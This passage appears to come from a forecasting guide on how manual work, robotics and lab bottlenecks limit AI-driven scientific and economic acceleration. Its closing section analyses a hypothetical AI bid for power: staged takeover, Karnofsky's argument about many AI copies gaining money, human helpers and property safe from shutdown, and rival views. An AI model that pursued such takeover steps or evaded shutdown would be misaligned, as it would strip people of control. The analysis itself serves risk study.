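This calculation puts the thinkism argument in numbers, and it assumes that the AI doesn't change the bench work. But *Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments: running each one faster, running them more efficiently, running several at once, and choosing the useful ones. Suppose the 40 weeks consist of ten consecutive four-week rounds. Four rounds only repeat experiments that failed for avoidable technical reasons, such as contamination. Three others test ideas that a better reading of the earlier results would have ruled out. Two of the remaining three don't depend on each other and could run at the same time.

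| Thinking is instant, and the AI also... | Rounds in sequence | Weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing at the bench | 10 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| prevents the technical failures | 6 | 24 | 4.2 times |
| skips the three uninformative rounds | 3 | 12 | 8.3 times |
| runs two of the last three side by side | 2 | 8 | 12.5 times |

Preventing failures can bring a large gain because small errors add up over a chain of steps. Ding and Wang work this out for software agents that buy supplies, and the same arithmetic applies to lab work. If each of an experiment's six steps works 90% of the time, the whole experiment works 53% of the time. At 98% a step, it works 89% of the time, and the average number of attempts falls from 1.9 to 1.1, which alone cuts ten rounds to six.

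I chose the other numbers to make the steps easy to see, and real projects will differ. The example still shows why two sensible people can look at the same laboratory and expect a speedup of 2.5 times or 12 times. A speedup of 100 times is much harder because the project would have to finish in one week, and a single round takes four. That would require a different kind of experiment, such as one in a test tube instead of a mouse.

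The 2.5-fold estimate can also be too high, because scientists do a lot of their thinking while they wait for cells to grow, and making that thinking instant saves no time. If 20 of the 60 weeks of thinking overlapped with bench work, the project would take 80 weeks today and 40 with instant thinking, so it would be only twice as fast. A forecaster should therefore estimate the bench share of a real project by asking how long it would take if every decision were immediate, instead of adding up the hours people spend at their desks.

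### Novices with an AI adviser

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best evidence on whether AI's advice helps people do hands-on laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had to learn tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

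The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Differences on individual tasks were not statistically significant either, though the AI group was ahead on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6.

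So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Experts and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed, so they overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

Some of the failures came from wrong information rather than a lack of manual skill. In assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong reagents, mistakes that a better model could avoid without a body. Over half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells using only the internet, though biologists had expected this to depend on skills learned from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that seeing someone do a task can help more than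 reading a description of it.

The trial is a poor test of an AI that directs people. Participants chose when to ask for help, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected each movement might do much better, as might one that instructed trained technicians. Participants also mostly used models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced several times, because GPT-5 arrived only on the 28th day. The result is a reasonable baseline for mid-2025 but a poor estimate of what novices could do with GPT-6 Astra.

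### Laboratories that AI runs

In a project that OpenAI announced in February 2026, GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots combined them in plates with 384 small wells and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

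After six rounds, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report testing 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates over six months. OpenAI's announcement gives higher figures of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

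Each reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds in sequence needed at least five days, or about 3% of the six months. Much of the rest presumably went on running hundreds of plates through a limited number of machines and on changes that people made between rounds. For this kind of chemistry, the minimum time that Kelly stresses was far from the actual limit, and more machines would probably have shortened the project a lot. In a study of ageing in mice, the minimum time would be a much larger share of the total.

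People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They prepared the reagents, loaded the machines, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 proposed but the laboratory didn't have. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA. In the first round, results from identical mixtures on the same plate varied by more than 40% until staff changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. The $422 figure is for reactions in 2-millilitre tubes, which the team tested by hand. The same recipe yielded only a tenth as much protein in the small wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture.

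This makes it hard to say how much GPT-5 contributed. Results jumped in the fourth round, when the model gained a computer, the internet and the paper describing the previous best recipe, but the improved extract and DNA arrived at the same time. The comparison is with an earlier published recipe, so it doesn't show how people or older optimisation software would have done with the same robots. OpenAI also notes that the work covered one protein and one system. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a current model might need fewer rounds or might run into the same physical problems just as often.

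Earlier systems were narrower. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the chemistry agent ChemCrow planned and carried out selected syntheses within an expert-designed workflow. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, became well known for the new materials it reportedly made. In January 2026 its creators corrected their claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. The robots ran, but identifying what they had made was harder, and that depends mostly on judgement rather than physical handling.

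Descriptions of future laboratories tend to give the physical work to machines and the interpretation to people. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) sketches a search for catalysts in which AI agents run the whole loop while people edit the assumptions and interpret the results. At Ginkgo, by contrast, GPT-5 did most of the interpreting and people handled the liquids that the robots couldn't. If Ginkgo's pattern is the usual one, better AI reasoning will increase the demand for laboratory staff before robots reduce it.

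### Clinical trials

Clinical trials involve a lot of human contact, but a shortage of robots is not what slows them. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because a small benefit takes many patients to detect. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 / d² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, where d is the benefit divided by the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs about 25. If AI designs drugs that work better, trials can be smaller without any change to the rules that govern them.

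Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which were approved in nine months. He expects that taking about a year from start to finish for a drug would be compatible with the decade he forecasts. But COVID spread so quickly that the trials soon had enough infections to compare, and governments were in a hurry. Testing a drug that slows ageing would mean waiting for people to age, unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted the result. Amodei says that such a sign may be the most important thing missing. Rare side effects also don't appear any sooner when a drug has a larger benefit.

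Some of the delay is administrative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the US regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

### Whose hands do the work?

An AI without a body can get bench work done in several ways. It can instruct technicians, as Amodei imagines, the way a professor directs graduate students. It can order from contract laboratories, as even the novices in the Hong trial did when they sent DNA to a company that returned the sequence within a day. And it can use fixed automation, machines that repeat a limited set of movements in a place built for them.

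Ginkgo's laboratory is of the last kind. Each cart holds one instrument, an arm moves standard-size plates on and off it, and a track carries them to the next cart. The arm never has to recognise an unfamiliar object or judge how hard to squeeze it. The useful expertise therefore belongs to engineers who build laboratory automation, not to roboticists who study humanoid balance, household clutter or artificial fingers. The engineers know how often such machines jam, which liquids they dispense badly and how long it takes to set one up for a new procedure.

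General dexterity matters more where the work isn't standard. Operating on a mouse, repairing an instrument and building a new one all need hands that can adapt, and a roboticist's doubt that robots will have them soon is informed. This particularly affects Amodei's forecast, because he expects most of the acceleration to come from new tools for measurement and intervention. The first version of a new microscope or neural probe is among the least standard objects in a laboratory, so for many years the AI would depend on skilled people to build its most valuable inventions.

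The forecaster then needs to estimate how many such people there are. Running ten times as many experiments by hand takes about ten times as many technicians, and the Hong trial suggests that beginners with a mid-2025 AI adviser don't become competent at the harder tasks in eight weeks. But over half of them did learn to grow cells, so an AI could probably give the simpler work to newcomers and keep experienced staff for the rest. Laboratory managers who train technicians could estimate how much more work labs could do this way.

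## Estimate how far manual work limits industry and growth

A laboratory can train more technicians to run ten times as many experiments, but a country that wants ten times as many houses, roads and power lines would run out of people to train. A forecaster who expects purely cognitive AI to cause explosive growth therefore has to estimate how far output can rise while people still do the manual work.

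### A ceiling on output

Economists study this with models of weak links, and the formula Davidson used for researchers and chips works here too. Let C be the amount of cognitive work, P the amount of physical work and Y the economy's output, all set to 1 today:

Y = (0.5 × C^r + 0.5 × P^r)^(1/r)

The elasticity of substitution is again 1 / (1 − r). Suppose AI multiplies cognitive work, C, by 100 while physical work, P, stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1 / 0.505, or 1.98. Unlimited cognitive work can't raise output past 2, because the physical term in the denominator stays at 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × P, and output reaches 10.

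| Elasticity | Output with C = 100, P = 1 | Ceiling however large C becomes | Output with C = 100, P = 10 | Share of income paid for cognitive work when C = 100, P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 11.9 | almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 18.2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | none | 31.6 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | none | 43 | 91% |

In the 0.5 row, a hundredfold increase in thinking doubles output, and a tenfold increase in manual work then multiplies it by nine. The ceiling again depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would be 3 if physical work had a weight of one third and 1.5 if it had a weight of two thirds.

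Kording and Marinescu (2025) call the effect intelligence saturation in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. Kording's example in Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work, wages, jobs* is restacking a pile of books on a table. A cleverer person might do it faster, but moving the books by hand takes a certain minimum time. In Kording and Marinescu's model, AI gets cheaper much faster than machines and buildings do, so it takes over mental work first and pushes people into manual jobs. Wages in their baseline simulation rise at first and fall later, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026).

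### Evidence on the elasticity

As with AI research, every estimate of the elasticity extrapolates from changes far smaller than a hundredfold rise in cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, study the history of automation in major US industries. They assume that the tasks machines take over next are, on average, those in which people are least productive, which they connect with Moravec's paradox. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth therefore comes largely from shifting more tasks to machines, but the tasks left to people hold it back.

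Bayesian Investor's critical post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives Jones and Tonetti's elasticity as 0.2 and their rate of automation as about 2% of tasks a year. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, people will still be doing one task in twenty after about 150 years. An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper found that this acceleration would make output only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise be.

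*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general-purpose AI will be. The objection is good for desk work, because a century of machines that each did one job is weak evidence about a machine that can learn any job. It is much weaker for manual tasks, which purely cognitive AI can't take over however general it is.

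Past gains in computing show that output depends on other inputs too, but they don't show that those inputs set a ceiling. In a popular argument for weak links, Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. That would also be true at an elasticity of substitution of 1 if computing had a small weight. With a weight of 3%, output would have risen by a factor of (10^8)^0.03, or about 1.7.

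Matthew Barnett argues, by contrast, that automating remote work could produce very large growth. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates what fraction of tasks people could do remotely, and explains that the effect of automating them depends on how easily remote work substitutes for other work. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, his argument needs an elasticity of substitution far above 1, and today's overall elasticity can't rule out a bottleneck.

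Suppose remote work can replace 90% of what people now do in person, as when a video call replaces a visit, but nothing can replace the other 10%, such as fitting a pipe. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5. Doubling the replaceable part then raises output by 82%, so an economist who looked only at that doubling would see hardly any bottleneck. Yet however much the replaceable part grows, output can never exceed ten times its starting level, because the amount of irreplaceable work stays fixed.

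Income shares would be a better guide as AI improves. If cognitive work gets much cheaper and its share of income collapses, the elasticity is below 1 and manual work is becoming the constraint. If its share rises instead, the elasticity is above 1. The last column of the table shows how far apart these outcomes are. In 2026 income shares give forecasters only weak evidence, because AI has taken over only part of most desk jobs.

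The choice of elasticity matters less once machines can also do the manual work. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth greatly under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. *Explosive growth from substitution* gives two conditions under which growth would largely escape the limit set by the number of workers. The AI sector must become a large majority of the economy, and the sector and its whole supply chain must need very little labour. A company with no staff at its data centre would still not meet the second condition if people mined its copper and built its transformers.

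Jones notes that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks, since breaking one link can ruin the whole chain, for instance if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

### Physical work as a computing cost

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do every job, given enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue indefinitely unless the amount of that work grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. He calls other work supplementary, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

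In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If one essential job were left to people, everything else would expand while that job stayed the same size, until the job became so valuable that it was worth using computers there too. Once computers do all of this work, output grows at the same rate as computing power. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

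Restrepo reaches this conclusion by assuming that computers can control machines wherever a job requires hands, and that computing power will keep growing at a given rate. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, criticise the second assumption and add that materials such as rare earths may stay scarce whatever AI can do. Their criticism bears on manual work because somebody has to build the chips, data centres and power stations. They also cite an analysis of computer vision which found that, for many tasks, employing people would stay cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

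Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the roboticist's doubt to this model by assuming that physical tasks take much more computation. In his example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 arithmetic operations and an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times more. The economy has a billion hours of labour to replace and starts with enough computing power for 10^22 operations a year. Computing power grows by about 22% a year, so machines can do the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

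The 81 years between those dates depend on just two of his numbers, the cost ratio and the growth rate:

years between = ln(cost ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the gap shrinks to about 18 years. The stock of AI chips has recently grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of computing needs used here, ten million, is also the highest Bara's figures allow. He puts reasoning at 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second and skilled movement at 10^15 to 10^18, so the ratio could be as low as 100.

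| Physical work costs | Gap if computing grows 22% a year | 2.5 times a year | 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times more | 23 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 30,000 times more | 52 years | 11 years | 9 years |
| 10 million times more | 81 years | 18 years | 14 years |

Better algorithms, which Bara leaves out, would narrow these gaps further. If they cut the computing needed for robot control to a third each year, as they have for language models, and available computing grew 3.3-fold a year, even the ten-million-fold gap would close in seven years. It is unclear whether algorithms for robot control would improve that quickly.

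Bara's starting dates have other problems. He gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10^22 operations a second, then uses the same number for a whole year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the yearly figure should be about 3 × 10^29. With that correction, machines could do the physical work after six years instead of 92. But he counts only a billion hours of labour, which is what half a million full-time workers do in a year. Replacing about 3.5 billion workers would take roughly 50 years at his growth rate, or 11 years if computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year.

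The corrected model also implies that today's chips could already do all the world's cognitive work 450 times over. They don't, because doing a job takes know-how as well as computing power. The model contains no robots and treats a hand as an amount of computation, although many of the roboticist's complaints are about motors, skin and wear.

In Bara's most pessimistic case, machines can never do some essential physical work, yet output can still grow quickly. He combines cognitive and physical work at an elasticity of substitution of 1, so with equal weights and no growth in physical work, output grows by the square root of the growth in computing. If computing grows 2.5 times a year, output rises by 58% a year. His paper is mostly about whether workers keep a share of income, and the assumption that machines can never do this work matters a great deal for that question. For growth, it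 matters less than the choice of elasticity.

### AI-directed human labour

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines ever faster, into three stages: AI-directed human labour, robot factories that need no people, and very small machines that assemble things at the atomic scale. The first stage requires no advance in robotics. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them, corrects them and reorganises the factory around them.

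Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains and round down:

- about 2 times from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best
- about 3 times from running every firm as well as the top firms
- about 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs

The estimate of how much coaching could raise an individual's output is based on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. That range seems a reasonable limit on what coaching could achieve, but it is less clear that coaching could bring most people up to it. The Hong trial doesn't settle this, because its chatbots helped the novices only when asked.

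The threefold gain is more doubtful. Top firms often have better machines and locations as well as better managers, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that AI would improve equipment much more slowly. Good management is also cognitive work, which is already included in C in the two-input formula. If the forecaster leaves out the threefold gain, P rises fourfold instead of tenfold, and at an elasticity of 0.5 with C at 100, output reaches 7.7 instead of 18.2. Even without robots, both figures are far above the ceiling of 2 that applied when physical work couldn't grow.

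Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described the same stage to 80,000 Hours. He imagines companies hiring millions of people who know nothing about construction and having a superintelligent AI, one far better than any person at everything, coach them through their phones. He bases the speed on how the American economy converted during the Second World War, when car factories switched to making bombers, and guesses that AI managers could go about five times faster.

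That factor comes from a series of guesses. Kokotajlo supposes that Elon Musk builds up industry perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. The wartime comparison is better evidence, but in the 1940s the government could order factories to convert. He expects military competition with China to create similar urgency. A forecaster who doubts that should give this stage a decade rather than a year.

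### Robots that build robots

In Davidson and Hadshar's next stage, machines do all the manual work, including making more machines. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control today's machines as well as people control their bodies.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods compares the value manufacturers add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In the US, the first is about half the second, so factories devoted to copying themselves would need about two years to do it. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this to a year or less. Their other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. A $100,000 robot working day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in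 five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the salaried staff.

They call the work a rough research note, and their conclusions aren't quite consistent. The main text settles on a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years", partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. They expect growth to speed up as production gets cheaper, with the doubling time halving after every one to five doublings. If it starts at a year and halves after every three, ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would take a little over five years instead of ten. They speculate that in the last stage the doubling time could fall to days or weeks, like those of fruit flies and rats.

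Binder gets a similar speed from much more detailed data. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind his article, adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then computes the fastest possible growth if labour were free and the economy reinvested everything it made. Using tables for 402 American industries in 2017, Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

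Real economies take decades to double, which makes the figure seem implausible at first. Binder explains that people now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. Robot workers would make extra factories worth building. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. The estimate does not rely on new inventions.

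Today's economy has very few of the machines that such growth would start from. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* treats them as a separate sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of the existing economy's output. In a simplified version with yearly doubling, this sector's net output after t years is

s × Y × (2^t − 1)

where Y is the size of today's economy and s is the share it contributes. The new sector overtakes the old one when 2^t = 1 + 1/s. That takes 6.7 years if s is 1%, 4.4 years if it is 5% and 2.6 years if it is 20%. A smaller investment delays the explosion by a few years without slowing its eventual pace. Binder's fuller simulation also has production taking several years to double, with electricity supply doubling in about four.

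All this describes what an economy could do if AI could already run the machines. The person who crossposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, to the Effective Altruism Forum makes this criticism, writing that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder's remote-control argument covers only AI that can do every remote job, so his timeline wouldn't start with purely cognitive AI that can't yet do them all.

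### The last tasks that need people

Binder's answer to weak links is that people freed from other work could do the tasks machines can't. If one task in 20 still needs a person, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He thinks engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. The table shows how long engineers would have if output doubled every year and everybody moved to the remaining tasks.

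| Share of tasks that still need people | Growth before workers run short | Time that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 times | 1 year |
| 1 in 5 | 5 times | 2.3 years |
| 1 in 20 | 20 times | 4.3 years |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 6.6 years |

So under Binder's answer, engineers would have about four years to automate the tasks that every earlier attempt has failed to automate. At the historical rate of 2% a year, people would still be doing over 90% of those tasks after four years. AI researchers working on the problem might automate them much faster, but Binder doesn't explain why four years should be enough.

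He also assumes that people can switch jobs quickly. A former accountant could carry bricks within a day but would need years to learn to repair a high-voltage line safely, and the tasks left to people would probably include many that need such long training. AI-directed labour would help most with these tasks, if an AI could guide a beginner through skilled repair work.

Roboticists have more specific reasons for expecting such tasks to remain. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could hold 9 and the advanced Shadow hand only 4. Electric motors also work badly at the size of a finger joint, because smaller motors lose a larger share of their power as heat. The magazine concludes that better control of existing hardware would make some useful tasks possible, but not all of them.

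Binder replies that much of this dexterity is needed only because people designed factories for people. A robot doesn't have to hold a drill by its handle if the drill is bolted to its arm. This works well in a new factory, which engineers can lay out as they like, but badly for repairs. A repairer has to deal with the pipes, wiring and machines already there, often in cramped spaces and after something has broken in an unexpected way.

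Robot repairs matter too. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at a third of human speed and spent half its time out of action, it would take eight months, and if its hands also wore out after six months, it would never pay for itself. Still, Binder finds that making the robots and chips ten times more expensive wouldn't change his estimated growth rate much. A robot that is six times less productive is within that margin, but the coding agents that took 30 minutes to do a 20-second task with a robot arm were 90 times slower than a person, well outside it.

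A forecaster can use this to sort a roboticist's complaints about industry. If robots are moderately slow, expensive and unreliable, Binder's explosion starts later but proceeds at nearly the same speed. If robots can't do a necessary task at any price, people have to do it, and the number of people then limits growth.

Tacit knowledge raises a similar problem. Kokotajlo expects companies to buy car factories and convert them, because cars and robots use similar parts and materials. But a converted factory keeps running only if someone knows what each machine does when it starts to fail, and much of that knowledge is unwritten, as Lee said of chip plants. An AI could learn it by watching the staff, if they still work there.

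### Can AI speed up robotics research?

The time it takes to automate the last tasks depends on how much AI would speed up robotics. Davidson and Hadshar think the efficiency of robot technology currently doubles every one to four years, which is slower than for AI software. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, when the bank had forecast 15 to 20%. That fall came before automated researchers had contributed anything.

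AI could help most with robots' software. Automated researchers could design better training methods and more realistic simulations for robots to practise in, although someone would have to check the results on real machines. The researchers could also learn from more data as robots spread, since every working robot records its successes and failures. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence would by definition learn to steer a robot from as little practice as a person needs. That definition is fair, but it doesn't establish when such an AI will exist.

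Hardware improves more slowly because materials and wear limit it. Inference Magazine surveys a British research programme that is funding new kinds of artificial skin, muscles and gearboxes. One group has a material that contracts like muscle when current runs through it, but only at very high voltage.

Suppose a new robot finger takes eight rounds of development, each with a month of design, a month of building and a month of wear testing, for a total of 24 months. If AI made design instant, the project would take 16 months, only 1.5 times faster. If the AI also tested many versions side by side and needed three rounds instead of eight, the project would take six months, four times faster than today. A tenfold speed-up would mean finishing in about ten weeks, barely longer than one round of building and testing. Better simulations might replace some of the wear tests, which seems to be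 the main way to get a speed-up above about four times. Inference Magazine asks how good such simulations can get, and a roboticist who has seen simulations get friction and soft materials wrong would have a well-informed answer.

A fourfold speed-up would shorten Davidson and Hadshar's range for a doubling in efficiency from one to four years to three months to a year. Someone who expected a capable household robot in 40 years at today's pace would have to expect it in ten. Binder's four-year deadline would still be hard to meet, because a problem that would have taken 20 years would take five.

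### Robots in 2026

Robot prices are falling faster than robots' abilities are improving. In August 2026 Binder put the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 humanoid at around $13,500 and reported that Tesla was aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. He says that today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can run robot arms and fly drones. But in their survey, Rivière and Denain found no household chore that robots could do outside the laboratory, so such demonstrations are still far from a dependable product.

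Davidson and Hadshar estimated in May 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Most were greeters and companions that can't do a labourer's job, including about 27,000 of SoftBank's Pepper and 19,000 of its smaller Nao. Davidson and Hadshar cite an industry press release that puts the number of factory robots at about 4 million, but these are mainly arms that repeat fixed movements. The 2025 humanoid total may already be well out of date, and the number of Peppers made is weak evidence of how fast useful robots would spread.

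Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. Going from 100,000 to 10 million takes 6.6 doublings, which would take 13 years at the two-year pace of solar panels and smartphones, or nearly seven at one doubling a year. To get there in three and a half years, the stock would have to double about every six months. Kokotajlo thinks Ukraine went from perhaps a few hundred drones a year to several million during the war, which is faster still, though he is unsure of the starting figure. Drones have propellers instead of hands and are meant to be used up, so they are easier to make in bulk than robots that have to work for years.

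### How long physical work stays scarce

A forecaster can use the two-input formula to find out how much a roboticist's dates matter to her. Suppose she expects AI to multiply cognitive work by 100 by 2038, and AI-directed labour to raise physical work fourfold. One roboticist tells her that robots will be able to do general manual work from 2038, after which the total amount of physical work doubles every two years. Another says 2060. Their answers give these levels of output in 2045, as multiples of today's:

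| Elasticity | Robots from 2038 | Robots from 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 67 | 20 |
| 2 | 70 | 36 |

The roboticists' disagreement changes output eightfold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 but only twofold at an elasticity of 2. When robots will work therefore matters much more if physical work is a weak link than if cognitive work can replace most of it.

Roboticists can say which jobs a robot would fail even with a skilled person controlling it, how long its hands last in daily use, and how far they trust a simulation to replace a wear test. Manufacturing engineers are better placed to judge how quickly a car plant could switch to making robots, and construction managers to judge how much an untrained crew could build with an expert advising each worker. Estimating the elasticity is a job for economists, whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

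How much this changes her forecast depends on the event she chose. If she is forecasting that output doubles by 2045, she can leave robots out, because every value in the table is well above 2. If she is forecasting a tenfold rise and thinks the elasticity is about 0.5, her forecast depends on which roboticist is right.

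## Find the physical steps in an AI bid for power

Industry needs more manual work for every extra house or power line, but anyone who seizes control of a country takes over workers who are already doing their jobs. A bid for power is an attempt by AI systems to take control of the world away from people. Whether it requires robots depends on the stage:

| Stage | Physical work | Does it need robots? |
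|---|---|---|
| Gaining money and access through computers | Running the data centres that the AI already uses | No |
| Persuading, paying or threatening people | Whatever the helpers do | No |
| Holding power while people run the power stations | Nearly all the work of an industrial economy, and some means of force | Not for the ordinary work, though armed drones might help |
| Doing without people | All of it | Yes, or some other machinery that can copy itself |

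An AI needn't go through the stages in this order, and it could stop at the third.

### The case that an AI without a body could win

Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs kill everyone, enslave them or forcibly contain them. He asks only whether AIs could do this, leaving aside why they would want to. He assumes that AI able to do more or less any intellectual task a person can do remotely will arrive around 2036, but he does not assume it has superhuman abilities.

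His argument starts from numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can run a great many copies. He supposes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10^14 a second:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number would grow.

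These inputs are rough. Karnofsky took them from a report by Cotra, but his running cost is a tenth of her central estimate. Her figure gives about 30 million copies, which is still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. A reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that once the system had been shown to work, somebody would probably provide at least as much money again.

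Getting from many copies to victory is harder. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we should be worried about them. This is a good answer to the objection that an AI has no hands, since these people could hire workers, buy companies and break into computers. But nobody could travel to the other planet and switch its computers off, whereas an AI's servers are in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity.

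Karnofsky accepts this, so the AIs in his scenario need property where they are safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, a government might shelter them as part of a deal, or the AIs might hide what they were doing on a company's own servers. They would then build up factories, robots and weapons, or take control of other people's. He calls this part speculative. Even on his account, AIs that start without bodies end up with a lot of physical equipment, although he expects people to have already put AIs in charge of much of it because it was profitable.

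*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives people a smaller role. As Cotra described its view to 80,000 Hours, AI rather suddenly becomes so much smarter than people that we are like mice or ants beside it, and it can then change the physical world almost at once, for example by inventing tiny self-copying machines. If that is possible, a roboticist's doubts about robots' motors and fingers don't matter. The relevant doubt is Kelly's, that nobody can invent such machines by thought alone, without years of experiments.

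### Control of physical things and institutions

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor deny that ability alone gives an AI power, which they define as the capacity to change one's surroundings. Narayanan told a podcast that power belongs to an AI system and its environment together, and that people control the environment (Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). On this view, an AI that is brilliant at finance has no power over a bank until the bank connects it to the accounts.

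dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes the dispute as one about a chain of causes. People who fear superintelligence treat a more capable model as more or less the same thing as a more powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor put institutions, incentives and regulation between the two, and look for safety there. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis that the chain from capability to social impact is long, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

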